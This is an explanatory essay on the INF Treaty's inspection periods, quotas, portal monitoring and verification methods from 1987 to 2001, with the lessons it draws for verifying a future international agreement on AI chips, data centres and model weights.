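# Inspection periods after missile elimination in the INF and START treaties, and their use in an AI agreement

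## What a fixed inspection period is

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty committed the United States and the Soviet Union to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. Western governments worried most about the Soviet SS-20, a mobile ballistic missile with three warheads. According to an inspection history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Soviet crew blew up the last two declared SS-20s at the Kapustin Yar test range on 12 May 1991 while American inspectors watched, though other accounts put the date a day earlier or later. Each side continued to inspect the other's former missile sites for another ten years, until 31 May 2001, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001).

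A fixed inspection period is a span of years, agreed in advance, during which each party to a treaty may send inspectors onto the other's territory. The INF Treaty's period lasted thirteen years, and the missiles were gone after three, so inspections could continue for another ten. An agreement to limit artificial intelligence could also set such a period, because states that had closed computing sites or converted them to permitted work would need a way to show each other that the sites had stayed that way.

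### Four clocks

The INF Treaty had no end date, but its inspection rights lasted thirteen years. Accounts of the treaty also mention periods of three years and six months, and it is easy to mix all of these up. Even Roland Lajoie, who ran the On-Site Inspection Agency, the American body that carried out the inspections, spoke of the treaty's thirteen-year life in *The INF Treaty*, a 1988 talk.

The deadline for elimination expired first. In arms control, elimination means the verified destruction of banned items and the closing of the sites that served them. The *INF Treaty Text* (1987) gave each side three years to eliminate its intermediate-range missiles (those flying more than 1,000 kilometres) and eighteen months to eliminate its shorter-range ones. The Soviet Union eliminated its last SS-20 launchers and transport vehicles on 28 May 1991, three days before the deadline.

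Inspection rights ran for a separate period of thirteen years, which also began at entry into force, regardless of when the destruction finished. The treaty's articles don't specify ten years of access after elimination. That figure comes from subtracting the three years allowed for elimination from the thirteen years of inspection rights. The earlier a party finished destroying its missiles, the longer it would have faced inspections afterwards. The Soviet shorter-range missiles were all gone by the end of October 1989, which left more than eleven years of inspection rights.

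The INF Treaty's duration was unlimited. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), which sent the treaty to the Senate with the State Department's analysis of each article, explains that this was because the treaty abolished two whole classes of weapon, while other agreements only limited weapons for a set number of years. The negotiators meant the ban to be permanent, but they did not ask for permanent inspections.

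A party could withdraw from the INF Treaty on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk, and it had to describe those events in its notice. No party gave notice for three decades. The United States did so on 2 February 2019, citing Russian violations, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

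Put together, the four clocks divide the treaty's history like this:

| Dates | Declared missiles | On-site inspection | The ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 1988 to 31 May 1991 | Both sides destroying them | Allowed | In force |
| 1 June 1991 to 31 May 2001 | None left | Allowed | In force |
| 1 June 2001 to 1 February 2019 | None left | No longer allowed | In force |
| 2 February to 2 August 2019 (notice period) | None left | No longer allowed | In force on paper, suspended by both sides |
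| After 2 August 2019 | No treaty limit | No longer allowed | Ended |

When an inspection period ends, the obligation remains in force, but the parties lose one way of checking it. Both sides were bound by the INF ban for more than seventeen years with no right to check it on the ground. They could still use national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. An American official pointed to these in *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*, the Arms Control Association's report on the deal that ended the inspections.

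### Why a verifier wants to come back

An inspector who watches a missile explode can confirm that it was destroyed, but can't tell whether the country has others it never declared. The Soviet Union listed 654 SS-20s and destroyed 654, and those totals would match even if it had hidden more. American officials took that possibility seriously. The White House described a provision that let the United States ask the Soviets, up to six times a year, to open the garage roofs at certain bases that housed the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the INF Treaty allowed. The United States could then check by satellite that no SS-20s were inside.

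Later visits help with this worry less than one might expect. Lajoie's teams could go only to declared sites, which a party had listed in the treaty's exchange of data, or to formerly declared sites, which had been listed but had since closed or changed their use. The treaty was not, he said, an "anyplace, anytime" regime. If a missile was in an unlisted warehouse, inspectors had no more access to it in 1999 than in 1989. Continued access plausibly did deter a cheater from using the old bases, which already had the roads, buildings and perimeter that a missile unit needs. A state that could not risk using them would have had to prepare a new site, where a satellite might notice the work.

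The risk of renewed production is a better reason for access, because a state can break a production ban at any time, whatever happened to its old stock. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, had assembled SS-20s and went on assembling SS-25s. The two missiles looked alike, and Lajoie said their second stages came within six inches of matching. The treaty therefore provided for portal monitoring, in which inspectors live beside a plant and continuously check what leaves its gates. Destroying every existing SS-20 could not show what was inside the next long canister to leave Votkinsk, so the uncertainty would last as long as the plant kept working.

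Once a side had removed the missiles from a base, the other side could make a closeout inspection, a single visit to confirm that the banned activity had ended. The owner could then put the base to other military use. The Soviets could turn an SS-20 base into an SS-25 base, for example, and had only to notify the Americans. A closeout inspection shows the state of a base on one day, and a conversion gives the owner a legitimate reason to bring missiles, vehicles and crews back afterwards. So the treaty kept former bases open to short-notice inspections, in which the team names its target only after it has arrived in the country. Each side had a yearly quota of these visits, which fell over time. Lajoie said his inspectors could also return to a closed site in Czechoslovakia that was reportedly going to become a sanatorium.

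A small quota of inspections can still have some effect, because the inspected state does not know which site the next team will choose. If it reuses a former base, inspectors could arrive there at a few hours' notice in any year of the period. But the state also knows the date after which no such visit can come, and a fixed period of any length has this weakness.

### Why the inspected state wants a last day

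The oldest objection to on-site inspection is that it exposes secrets. According to a retrospective in The American Conservative, the Soviet Union refused such inspections for decades because it feared the inspectors would be spies. The United States wanted to inspect Soviet sites but also wanted to keep Soviet officers out of its own factories. The White House told the Senate that the United States had insisted, for reasons of national security, on exempting missile production plants from every kind of inspection except portal monitoring.

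Inspectors also see things that the treaty does not cover. The Americans at Votkinsk had to examine SS-25s to rule out a disguised SS-20. Lajoie acknowledged that his people were "poking around a Soviet ICBM" (an intercontinental ballistic missile) to verify a treaty about shorter-range weapons. While both sides still had banned missiles to destroy, a host might accept that exposure to watch the other side destroy its missiles. After elimination, the exposure continues but the host gets less in return.

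Inspections cost the host money and disrupted its operations. According to Wolfgang Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, the host supplied and paid for the inspection team's transport, security and medical care. Within an hour of learning which site the team had picked, it had to stop the removal of any missiles, launchers or support equipment from that site, and it had to get the inspectors there within nine hours. Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had never joined the treaty, but they had American missiles on their soil, so they had to staff contact points around the clock and keep escorts ready. The load also differed between the two parties. When Lajoie spoke in 1988, 87 Americans were inspecting sites in the Soviet Union and 41 Soviet inspectors were at American bases.

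The longer inspectors go without finding a violation, the weaker the case for this burden looks to the host, and perhaps to the verifier. Lajoie hoped that within three years the Votkinsk post would have become "a rather sleepy night watchman's activity". Finding nothing may mean that the inspections are deterring violations or that nobody was tempted to cheat, and no one can tell which from the inspectors' reports.

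Each party to the INF Treaty was both verifier and host, so each government had both sets of reasons. A fixed period with a falling quota is a sensible compromise between them. The verifier gets the most access early, when it knows least about the other side's conduct, and the host gets a date on which the visits stop. But these reasons don't explain why the period should be thirteen years rather than eight or twenty. The worry about production also doesn't fade on any particular day, so the end of the period doesn't show that inspection had achieved its purpose.

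### After elimination and after withdrawal

A post-elimination inspection period is a fixed time after elimination during which inspectors may still visit, while the treaty remains in force. The INF Treaty had one, from 1991 to 2001. A post-withdrawal inspection period is a fixed time during which inspectors may still visit a state that has left the treaty. None of the INF Treaty's seventeen articles provided for this. The US withdrawal in 2019 did not test the idea either, because the inspection rights had expired eighteen years earlier.

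A state that gives six months' notice of withdrawal remains a party to the treaty until the notice expires. If the treaty's inspection rights are still in force when the state gives notice, inspectors are legally entitled to keep coming until the last day. This made no practical difference for the INF Treaty, because its inspection rights had already ended and both governments had suspended their participation when the notice period began.

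The INF record is evidence that states will tolerate inspectors for a long time while they remain in an agreement. It does not follow that they would tolerate inspectors after leaving, because withdrawal changes most of the conditions that made them willing to do so.

Between 1991 and 2001, a party that admitted inspectors could send its own in return, but a state that has withdrawn can't count on this exchange unless the remaining parties agree to continue it. Inspectors in the post-elimination years were checking that a party still had no banned missiles, so an honest host had little to fear from the result. A state that has withdrawn is no longer bound by the ban and may have left in order to build what the treaty prohibited. Inspectors would then be reporting the size and speed of a lawful build-up to the rivals it was aimed at. A government that has just declared its supreme interests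 in danger seems very unlikely to allow this.

The remedy for a refused inspection is also weaker after a state withdraws. A party that blocks an inspection while the treaty is in force breaks the treaty, and the other side can respond. The White House noted in 1988 that a party kept its rights under customary international law in the event of a material breach, in addition to its right to withdraw. Once a state has left, threatening to end the treaty with it has no effect. Some treaties have a survival clause, which keeps named obligations binding after withdrawal. If the clause covers inspections, refusing one is unlawful, but the clause does not give the state a reason to comply.

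The practical knowledge does carry over to an AI agreement, including how many people a team needs, how quickly a host can freeze a site, and how to tell two similar objects apart without dismantling them. The INF Treaty's post-elimination years are fairly good evidence that rivals still bound by a ban will admit inspectors long after the banned items are gone, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a state that has withdrawn would do the same.

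### Terms for an AI agreement

An AI agreement would deal with chips, data centres, training runs and model weights instead of missiles. AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic that modern AI systems need in enormous quantities. Companies install them, often by the tens of thousands, in data centres, which supply power, cooling and fast connections between chips. A training run is the computation, commonly lasting weeks or months, in which a system learns from data. It produces model weights, the numbers that determine how the trained system behaves, which are stored as computer files.

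States could agree to cap the number of chips at a site or the amount of computation in a single training run. They could also ban some kinds of training or close certain sites. A declared data centre would be a computing site listed under such an agreement, with its AI chips counted.

Chips, like missiles, are physical objects that an inspector can count. Model weights are harder to track because anyone who holds the files can copy them, and an inspector who watches a state delete one copy learns nothing about the others. Hidden stock is therefore a greater worry with weights than it was with SS-20s. Chips pose the same problem as converted sites, since a data centre that has stopped a forbidden training run can use the same chips the next morning to run permitted systems for paying customers. An inspector there would be in much the same position as the Americans at Votkinsk, watching a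 permitted activity that looks much like the banned one.

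## How the INF Treaty provided for thirteen years of inspections, 1987 to 1988

Of the eight paragraphs in Article XI of the INF Treaty, only the fifth, on short-notice inspections, and the sixth, on portal monitoring, gave rights that lasted thirteen years. The other inspections took place during the period of destruction and ended as that work finished, so access after elimination depended on these two provisions.

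| Paragraph | Inspection | Purpose | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Baseline | To check the numbers each side declared as of entry into force | From 30 to 90 days after entry into force |
| 4 | Closeout | To confirm that a base or support site had ended its banned activity | Within 60 days of the site's scheduled elimination |
| 5 | Short-notice | To count banned items at open sites and to revisit closed ones | 13 years from entry into force, within a yearly quota |
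| 6 | Portal monitoring | To check what left one missile plant on each side | From 30 days to 13 years after entry into force, with an earlier cut-off in some cases |
| 7 and 8 | Elimination | To confirm that the other side had completed the destruction procedures | While there were items left to destroy |

Baseline inspections gave both sides a starting count. Each party had thirty days to provide updated figures for everything it held on 1 June 1988, and the other side's inspectors then had sixty days to check them on site. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, Joseph Harahan's official history of the American inspection agency, reports that inspectors could visit 130 sites on the Soviet side and 31 on the American side, including bases in allied countries.

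Before announcing that a site was closing for good, a party had to remove the missiles, launchers and support equipment, destroy the structures that served them, and stop all related work, including training and repair. The other party then had sixty days to make its closeout inspection. If it sent nobody in that time, the site counted as eliminated.

Elimination inspections were the only compulsory ones. The White House told the Senate that the two governments needed to agree on which missiles had been eliminated and which remained, so each had to send inspectors to watch the eliminations. Paragraph 8 added an optional check for cases such as missiles lost in accidents or put on static display, and dummy missiles used for training.

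### Twenty visits a year, then fifteen, then ten

Paragraph 5 gave each party 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five. That comes to 60, 75 and 50, or 185 in all. About two-thirds of them, 125, fell after the deadline for elimination. The quotas applied to calendar years, although the three phases began and ended on 1 June. The White House gave the Senate the figure of 185 by multiplying each annual quota by the number of years in its phase, ignoring this mismatch.

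The two sides had equal inspection quotas, but the Soviet Union had far more sites. On Harahan's counts, fifteen visits a year could cover about one in nine Soviet sites and nearly half of the American ones. The 125 visits available to each side after elimination were too few for the United States to return to every Soviet site once, but enough for the Soviet Union to return to every American site four times. A Soviet commander with a former missile base therefore had less reason to expect a visit in any given year than his American counterpart did.

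Neither party could use more than half of a year's quota in any one basing country, the treaty's term for an ally with the missiles on its soil. West Germany could therefore receive at most ten Soviet visits a year at first and five a year by the end. A Belgian Chamber of Representatives paper on the treaty noted that nobody could estimate how much of the quota would be used in Belgium, because the quota was global.

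The United States also obtained inspection rights outside Article XI. In letters exchanged on 7 December 1987, the day before the signing, the Soviet Union agreed to as many as six inspections of silos that had once held the SS-4, an older intermediate-range missile.

Because the thirteen-year inspection period began at entry into force, five years of elimination would have left only eight years of inspection rights. Official descriptions at the time tended not to make this clear. The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, a narrative that accompanies the text, describes inspections during the three-year elimination period "and for ten years thereafter". A White House paper from the Moscow summit, held by the Reagan Library (1988), also gives ten years of short-notice inspections after the reductions, in addition to those during them. Both describe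 the plan accurately, but the treaty did not guarantee ten years of inspections after elimination.

A party had little to gain by stalling, since missing the deadline would have broken the treaty. The greater risk was that an honest delay, caused by an accident at a destruction site or a dispute over procedure, would have shortened the later period. Article XI has no provision for extending the thirteen years. An extension would probably have required an amendment, ratified by both countries in the same way as the original treaty.

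### Closed bases and closed factories

Paragraph 5(a) allowed inspections of working bases and support sites, where inspectors counted missiles, launchers and equipment and compared the totals with the declared data. Paragraph 5(b) allowed inspections of bases and support sites that a party had already eliminated. Once both sides had eliminated every listed site, as the treaty required, paragraph 5(a) no longer applied to any site. For the ten years after 1991, the right to make short-notice inspections depended on paragraph 5(b).

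The rule on conversion strengthened subparagraph (b). A party that wanted to use a listed base for missiles outside the treaty had to give thirty days' notice and, before converting the base, eliminate it under Article X, which involved removal and demolition. A converted base was therefore legally a former INF base, and the White House analysis gives this as the reason inspectors could keep visiting it.

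Inspectors could not enter an SS-25 base that had never been an SS-20 base, because it had never been on the list. The United States had to rely on its right to have the garage roofs opened for satellites, which ended after three years, or sooner if a treaty on strategic arms came into force. From June 1991, the INF Treaty would have let inspectors into a former SS-20 base but not into another base with the same missiles and the same kind of garage.

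In the spring of 1988 the two governments also had to settle how much of a base an inspection covered. The Soviets had wanted to limit inspectors to buildings they had singled out. The Senate postponed its debate while, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *All INF Treaty Verification Snags Settled, Senate Told*, some members accused Moscow of backsliding. The newspaper's *U.S., Soviets Settle All INF Snags* reported that in May the Soviets accepted that inspectors could enter every building within a base that had been associated with the missiles, and that the host could not refuse requests to use equipment such as cameras. Without that concession, subparagraph (b) would have been much less useful, because the host of a converted base could have decided which buildings inspectors could enter.

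The United States had insisted on exempting missile factories from inspection, and subparagraph (b) also excluded former missile production facilities. Inspectors could therefore return for thirteen years to a garage where a missile had once stood, but they could never enter the factory that had made it, even after it closed. Factories that made launchers were open to inspection, but test sites for research rockets, which the treaty permitted within limits, were not.

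Article VIII of the treaty partly made up for the exemption. From the thirtieth day after entry into force, neither side could keep a banned missile, or a stage of one, at a listed missile factory. A satellite photograph of one SS-20 in the yard would have shown a violation. Satellites could not see an assembly line under a roof, though, and the treaty dealt with that problem at only one plant on each side.

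### Why Votkinsk and Magna

Paragraph 6 allowed portal monitoring at any plant that did the final assembly of a ground-launched ballistic missile with a stage "outwardly similar" to a stage of a banned solid-fuel missile. In practice this applied to the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. Article VI let each side produce a permitted missile with at most one lookalike stage, provided that stage was not interchangeable with the banned one. Inspectors therefore had a physical difference to look for when a missile came through the gate.

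Both missiles were built at the same plant in Votkinsk. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus*, before the treaty was complete, Frank Carlucci, then Reagan's national security adviser, cited evidence that the missiles shared a plant and argued that this made on-site inspection paramount.

The United States had no plant that fitted the description because it was not assembling any permitted missile with a stage resembling one from a banned missile. Paragraph 6 required a party without such a plant to open an agreed former factory to inspection instead. The treaty named Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, Utah, which had produced both stages of the American Pershing II. Each side could station up to thirty inspectors at the other's plant.

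The fallback came from a Soviet demand for equal treatment. John Woodworth, the deputy American negotiator, recalled in an essay republished as Equipo Nizkor's *The INF Treaty is done, but lessons for policy remain* (2019) that the United States made almost all the verification requests and that the Soviets insisted every provision apply to both sides. The Soviets had first wanted something more valuable than Magna. In November 1987, after accepting monitors at one of their ballistic missile plants, they asked for comparable access to an American cruise missile plant. A senior American official ruled this out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shultz, Shevardnadze to Meet Monday on Summit Agenda*. When the American and Soviet foreign ministers, George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, met in Geneva later that month, an American official still called the demand for a comparable plant the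 chief obstacle to the treaty, the paper reported in *Shultz, Shevardnadze Hold ‘Constructive’ Talks*.

The treaty banned ground-launched cruise missiles as well as ballistic ones, but portal monitoring applied only to ballistic missile plants. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, an American record of talks between Shultz and Shevardnadze, Shevardnadze listed the final assembly points of ground-launched cruise missiles among the places whose inspection the experts needed to discuss, but the agreed text contained no such inspections.

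Portal monitoring could end before the thirteen years were up. If, after the second year, neither party assembled a missile with a lookalike stage for twelve consecutive months, both lost the right to monitor. They would regain it if either side began such assembly again. Harahan therefore describes the right as lasting at least three years and at most thirteen.

Because of the word "neither" in this rule, Soviet inspectors could stay at Magna for as long as the Soviet Union kept building SS-25s at Votkinsk, even though the United States was doing no such assembly. The White House's analysis paraphrases the rule in a way the *INF Treaty Text* doesn't support. In its version, twelve idle months by one party would end monitoring of that party's own plants, which could have removed the Soviet inspectors from Utah in 1991 while the Americans stayed at Votkinsk.

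Under the cut-off, monitoring could end early if the plant went idle, since the activity that made it necessary had stopped. But the INF right to monitor the gate would expire after thirteen years even if SS-25s were still coming through it. The short-notice inspection quota had no such cut-off and fell on a fixed schedule, regardless of what happened at the old bases.

### What withdrawal would have done to the thirteen years

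Article XV, which gave the treaty its unlimited duration and its six-month notice of withdrawal, did not mention inspectors.

Article XI did not provide for inspections to continue after a state withdrew from the treaty. Its rights belonged to "each Party" and applied to the sites of "the other Party", and a state that has completed its withdrawal is no longer a party. Inspections could therefore last up to thirteen years, but only while both states remained parties.

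If one side had given notice of withdrawal on 1 June 1995, the other could have used any remaining inspections from that year's fifteen until 1 December. Its inspection rights would then have ended, five and a half years before the thirteenth anniversary. The detailed rules would have lapsed on the same day, because the inspection protocol was an integral part of the treaty. An annex to that protocol protected inspectors from arrest and prosecution, so an inspector who stayed on after withdrawal would have lost that protection as well as the right to be at the site.

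### From "any time and place" to a list of sites

The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed gave inspectors less freedom than the United States had first proposed. Washington had sought on-site inspection in arms control for more than thirty years, with very little success. The nearest precedent was the Stockholm Document of 1986, under which European and North American states could send four-person teams to observe one another's large military exercises. According to Harahan, five inspections took place under it in 1987, one of them by the United States.

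In March 1987 the Reagan administration presented the Soviets with an unusually sweeping verification plan. It called for a "permanent presence" of each side's officials on the other's territory and for visits to suspect sites, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*. At the time, the two governments expected to keep 100 warheads each on intermediate-range missiles, so inspectors would have had to check that neither side exceeded that limit.

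The Soviet answer surprised the Americans. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that in April Gorbachev offered Shultz a verification regime that went further than the United States was ready to go. By July, according to the State Department's narrative, the Soviets had agreed in principle to exchange data, let observers watch the destruction, and open missile sites to inspection.

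In August, the United States reduced its own demands, giving the Soviets a plan with far fewer inspections and no resident inspectors at intermediate-range missile factories. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* reported several reasons for the change. Gorbachev had just accepted a total ban, which American spokesmen argued would be much easier to police than a limit of 100 warheads. The argument has some force, because any missile found under a ban is a violation, whereas under a limit inspectors would also have to know how many others exist. State Department spokeswoman Phyllis Oakley added that a ban would leave fewer opportunities for cheating, because the supporting bases and factories would be eliminated too.

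The other reasons concerned the Americans' exposure to inspection. Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, worried that the Soviets would use inspections to acquire unrelated American technology. Allied governments had also raised questions about inspectors on their territory. Oakley denied that the United States had softened its position, but the timing suggests that it had. Washington could demand access anywhere while it expected Moscow to refuse, and it looked harder at the drawbacks of reciprocal access once Moscow was inclined to agree.

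Oakley argued for dropping the factory inspectors because a banned missile's factory would have to be dismantled. This was wrong about Votkinsk, which had SS-25s to build, and by November the two sides were again negotiating over monitors at a Soviet plant. The August plan had also kept the broadest element of the March proposal, surprise visits to facilities where one side suspected illegal activity. Article XI has a fixed list of sites and includes no right to such visits. The National Security Archive calls the final arrangements "based on" the March proposal, which is fair as an account of where they began.

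Inspections on allied territory remained a sensitive issue until the end of the negotiations. When Shevardnadze arrived in Geneva on 22 November, he said difficult questions remained because they affected the territory of third countries as well as the two parties, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). Two days later, he and Shultz announced they had resolved all the remaining issues.

### Why thirteen years

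The treaty, the White House's article-by-article analysis and the State Department's narrative give no reason for choosing thirteen years or for lowering the quota.

The negotiators probably settled on a round ten years of access after elimination and added the three years of destruction, which would partly explain the thirteen-year total. This is only an inference from the schedule, in which the inspection quota first drops at the deadline for eliminating the missiles and the remaining ten years divide into two equal halves. Officials also routinely described the period as three years plus ten.

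Oakley's argument may explain the first drop. If a ban leaves fewer opportunities to cheat once the bases are gone, fewer inspections should be enough after 1991. But she was defending a smaller inspection plan in general, not a timetable. Her argument also does not explain the second drop, from fifteen visits a year to ten in 1996, since by then the bases would have been closed for five years and nothing else in the treaty changed.

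Domestic politics may have mattered too. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, argued that on-site inspection had to be a mainstay of the treaty for political reasons. Reagan had spent years attacking earlier agreements as unverifiable, so his own had to look easier to verify. That could explain why the administration wanted a long and visible inspection period, but not why the period was thirteen years rather than ten or fifteen.

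A fuller explanation may exist in the archives. A declassified negotiating history released by the CIA has a section on the American verification provisions of March 1987 and another on the Soviet draft treaty of 27 April. The congressional record may also contain one, since Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, testified repeatedly before both houses in 1988 and members submitted packages of questions, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2012). Shultz predicted in May that the two sides would probably argue over implementation "for 13 more years". The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5 on 27 May 1988, five days before the thirteen years began.

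## How the INF inspections worked, 1988 to 2001

American inspectors made their first visit under the treaty on 1 July 1988, to the SS-20 base at Rechitsa, according to the State Department. They had the declared numbers but also needed independent measurements of the missiles. That summer Commander John Williams of the US Navy took a team to six Soviet elimination sites, where they picked one missile, one launcher and one piece of support equipment at random from each missile system, then measured and weighed them. A Soviet team did the same with the American systems. Harahan reports that the results became the standard for all later inspections.

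For each missile system, the two governments also agreed on the smallest item that inspectors could look for. This mattered most after 1991, when inspectors at a closed base had nothing left to count. They looked instead for anything the size of a banned item, and for any shed or truck big enough to hold one.

### A short-notice visit, hour by hour

The inspecting side notified the other side's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, the office that handled treaty messages, at least sixteen hours before its team landed. Diplomatic clearance for a special flight into the Soviet Union could normally take up to thirty days, so the two governments made short-notice visits possible by approving air routes and aircraft types in advance and exchanging lists of inspectors and aircrew.

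The team had between four and twenty-four hours after landing to name the site it wanted to inspect. It had to enter at the designated airport nearest that site, so its choice of airport narrowed the list of possible sites. An American team that landed at Ulan-Ude in Siberia was bound for the eastern Soviet Union, while a team in Moscow could still choose among 72 bases and support sites. Soviet teams in Western Europe had much less chance of surprising their hosts. Italy and the Netherlands had only one listed site each, so landing in Rome revealed that a Soviet team was going to the cruise missile base at Comiso.

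At the airport, the host's escorts examined the inspection team's equipment. In December 1989 the two governments signed the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which included a procedure for disputes over equipment. If the escorts thought an item was not on the agreed list, or could do something unrelated to the inspection, the team leader could try to persuade them otherwise. If he failed, the item stayed behind, and he and the escorts' leader sent their views to their governments in writing.

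Once the team leader had named the site, the host country had nine hours to get the team there. Both countries kept aircraft ready for this. A Soviet team that landed at Washington could choose from five sites. Only one, a factory in Maryland, was within easy reach of the airport. The others were in Oklahoma, Alabama, Texas and Florida.

A base commander had at least twenty hours' warning that inspectors might come to his base, and up to nine hours' warning that they were coming. The site had to be frozen within an hour after the team named it, but before then a cheater could have moved hidden missiles. He would have had to do so every time a team landed at the relevant airport, and satellites might have detected the movement.

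At the site, the escorts briefed the team for up to an hour, using site diagrams, safety notes and a statement of the treaty items present. The team could have ten members, including at least two who spoke the host's language, and could split into smaller groups. It had 24 hours to finish the inspection. The leaders of the team and the escorts could agree to add up to eight hours, but they never did in the first three years.

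The inspectors carried all their equipment in by hand. An American team brought tape measures, a plumb line, portable scales, torches, compasses, seals that would show tampering, two Polaroid cameras and a radiation detector. Inspectors could wrap one of the tapes around a cylinder to read its diameter. Harahan calls this a "low" technology approach. It was enough for most of the work because the declared missiles had known lengths and diameters. Tamara McKenna, a Coast Guard lieutenant who served as a linguist on 34 inspections, listed the waiting among the hardest parts of the job.

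### Questions a team could not settle

Inspectors sometimes saw things they could not explain, such as a building that did not match its description in the treaty documents. The treaty called these ambiguities but did not formally define the word. The inspector first asked the senior escort to clarify. If the answer did not satisfy the team, the inspectors could record the question in their report and ask for a photograph. The escorts then took two Polaroids with the inspectors' camera, one for each side. Polaroids were a sensible choice because both sides could see the print before the team left.

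The two team leaders signed a report at the end of the visit, and each kept a copy. The report recorded the place, the time, the treaty paragraph that authorised the visit, what the team had done and any comments. Officials in the two capitals read the reports and decided which questions to pursue. The inspectors did not decide whether the other side had broken the treaty.

The parties could take questions to the Special Verification Commission, where their delegations met in Geneva from June 1988. The commission was meant to resolve compliance questions and agree on improvements to the inspections. It had no independent judge, so it could settle a dispute only when the delegations agreed.

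The commission seems to have been most useful for working out procedure. Problems at the two missile plants took up much of its first eighteen months, and the *Memorandum of Agreement* of December 1989 turned its solutions into detailed rules. Inspection quotas were set by calendar year, but the treaty's phases began in June, so the memorandum defined a calendar year as twelve months from entry into force. The State Department reports that the parties amended the memorandum sixteen times by 2001. These amendments let them adjust the inspections without renegotiating the treaty.

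It was less effective when the parties disagreed about what the treaty allowed. In 2000, Russia repeatedly complained about the American Hera, a target for missile defence tests that used two stages of a retired Minuteman II missile. According to the Arms Control Association, American officials were initially "puzzled" by the complaint. Steven Steiner, the American representative on the commission, maintained that Hera complied with the treaty. The complaint was about Hera's design and use, so a visit to a former missile base could not have settled it.

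### Telling an SS-25 from an SS-20

At a converted base, inspectors might find rows of sealed canisters on mobile launchers. The host would declare that each held an SS-25, which the treaty allowed. During the negotiations, the Americans had worried that a canister might hold an SS-20 instead, and inspectors could not rule that out by measuring the outside of the canister.

Nuclear warheads give off neutrons, some of which pass through the canister wall. The SS-25 carried one warhead and the SS-20 carried three, and FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, which reproduces part of Harahan's history, describes how inspectors used this difference. In the summer of 1989, Williams took a special team to two Soviet bases, one with SS-20s and one with SS-25s, and measured the fast neutrons coming from canisters at each. The Soviet escorts confirmed the readings on site, so both sides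 accepted the same benchmark.

At a converted base, inspectors set up their detector outside each canister while the escorts watched and kept their own record. The inspectors then compared each reading with the benchmark, presumably the SS-25 figure. If the two differed by no more than 50 per cent, the parties treated the missile as permitted; otherwise, the host had to open the canister and let the inspectors look inside.

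The margin was probably wide enough to allow for ordinary variation. If three warheads had given off three times as many neutrons as one, an SS-20 would have read 200 per cent above the benchmark, four times the permitted difference. The real ratio depended on the warheads' design, which is one reason the inspectors needed measurements from actual missiles. An empty canister, or one holding an unarmed missile, would also have failed because its reading would have been too low.

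But the detector could only distinguish missiles by their warheads, so a host that put a single suitable warhead on an SS-20 might have passed. The rules partly covered this by letting the inspectors choose one canister at random and have it opened, even if every reading was normal. At a base with nine canisters and one disguised missile, that check would have had a one-in-nine chance of finding the missile. The chance of detection rose with each additional hidden missile and each additional visit.

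The check also limited what the host had to reveal. Inspectors looked inside one canister, and inside others only if the readings were wrong. The Soviet Union could show that it had no SS-20s at a base without opening every SS-25 canister there, but it had to accept neutron measurements of the SS-25, which the treaty did not limit.

### At the gates of Votkinsk and Magna

Portal monitoring inspectors were on site all the time, so there was no element of surprise. Colonel Douglas Englund took the first American team to Votkinsk on 2 July 1988. The team's compound covered about two and a half acres beside the road and railway line, 50 yards from the plant's main exit. From there the inspectors watched the traffic and patrolled a 4.7-kilometre perimeter.

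Most of the thirty Americans allowed at the post were contractors. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived in February 1991, also took twelve-hour monitoring shifts in a small metal building. She wrote that residents had to ask permission a full day before leaving the compound, and that the Soviets refused about half the time.

SS-25s left Votkinsk in canisters on special railcars. Inspectors could learn little from the outside of a railcar, because the SS-20 and SS-25 had similar first stages, canisters and railcars. They relied on the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. They therefore had to detect a 20-centimetre difference inside a sealed canister.

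The treaty gave the American inspectors two ways to check for disguised missiles. Up to eight times a year, they could choose a missile at random and have the end of its canister opened. They could also X-ray the railcars with a large machine called CargoScan, which measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. Eight openings a year could deter the Soviets from sending out many disguised missiles, but only the X-ray machine could check every missile that left.

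The Soviet inspectors at Magna had more traffic to watch but an easier task. Hercules Plant Number 1 was still making rocket motors, and between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left each week. Colonel Anatoly Samarin's team began work on 5 July 1988. The United States had to declare any vehicle big enough to carry the first stage of a Pershing II and send it along a special road to the Soviet post. Inspectors there used a tape and a fixed rod to check whether the cargo was longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres. The 1989 memorandum lowered the length limit to 3.25 metres.

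The Soviet Union had the same right to install an X-ray machine but chose not to. No missile like the SS-25 came out of Magna, so the Soviets had less need to see inside a closed container. The Americans decided not to install weighing scales at Votkinsk.

Nearly all the rights applied to both plants, so conditions at one affected the other. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up the treatment of their colleagues in Utah, and the American commanders sometimes flew to Magna to see it for themselves. This link gave each host a reason to treat the other side's inspectors well, but it also meant that a quarrel at one plant could spread to the other.

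### The X-ray dispute of March 1990

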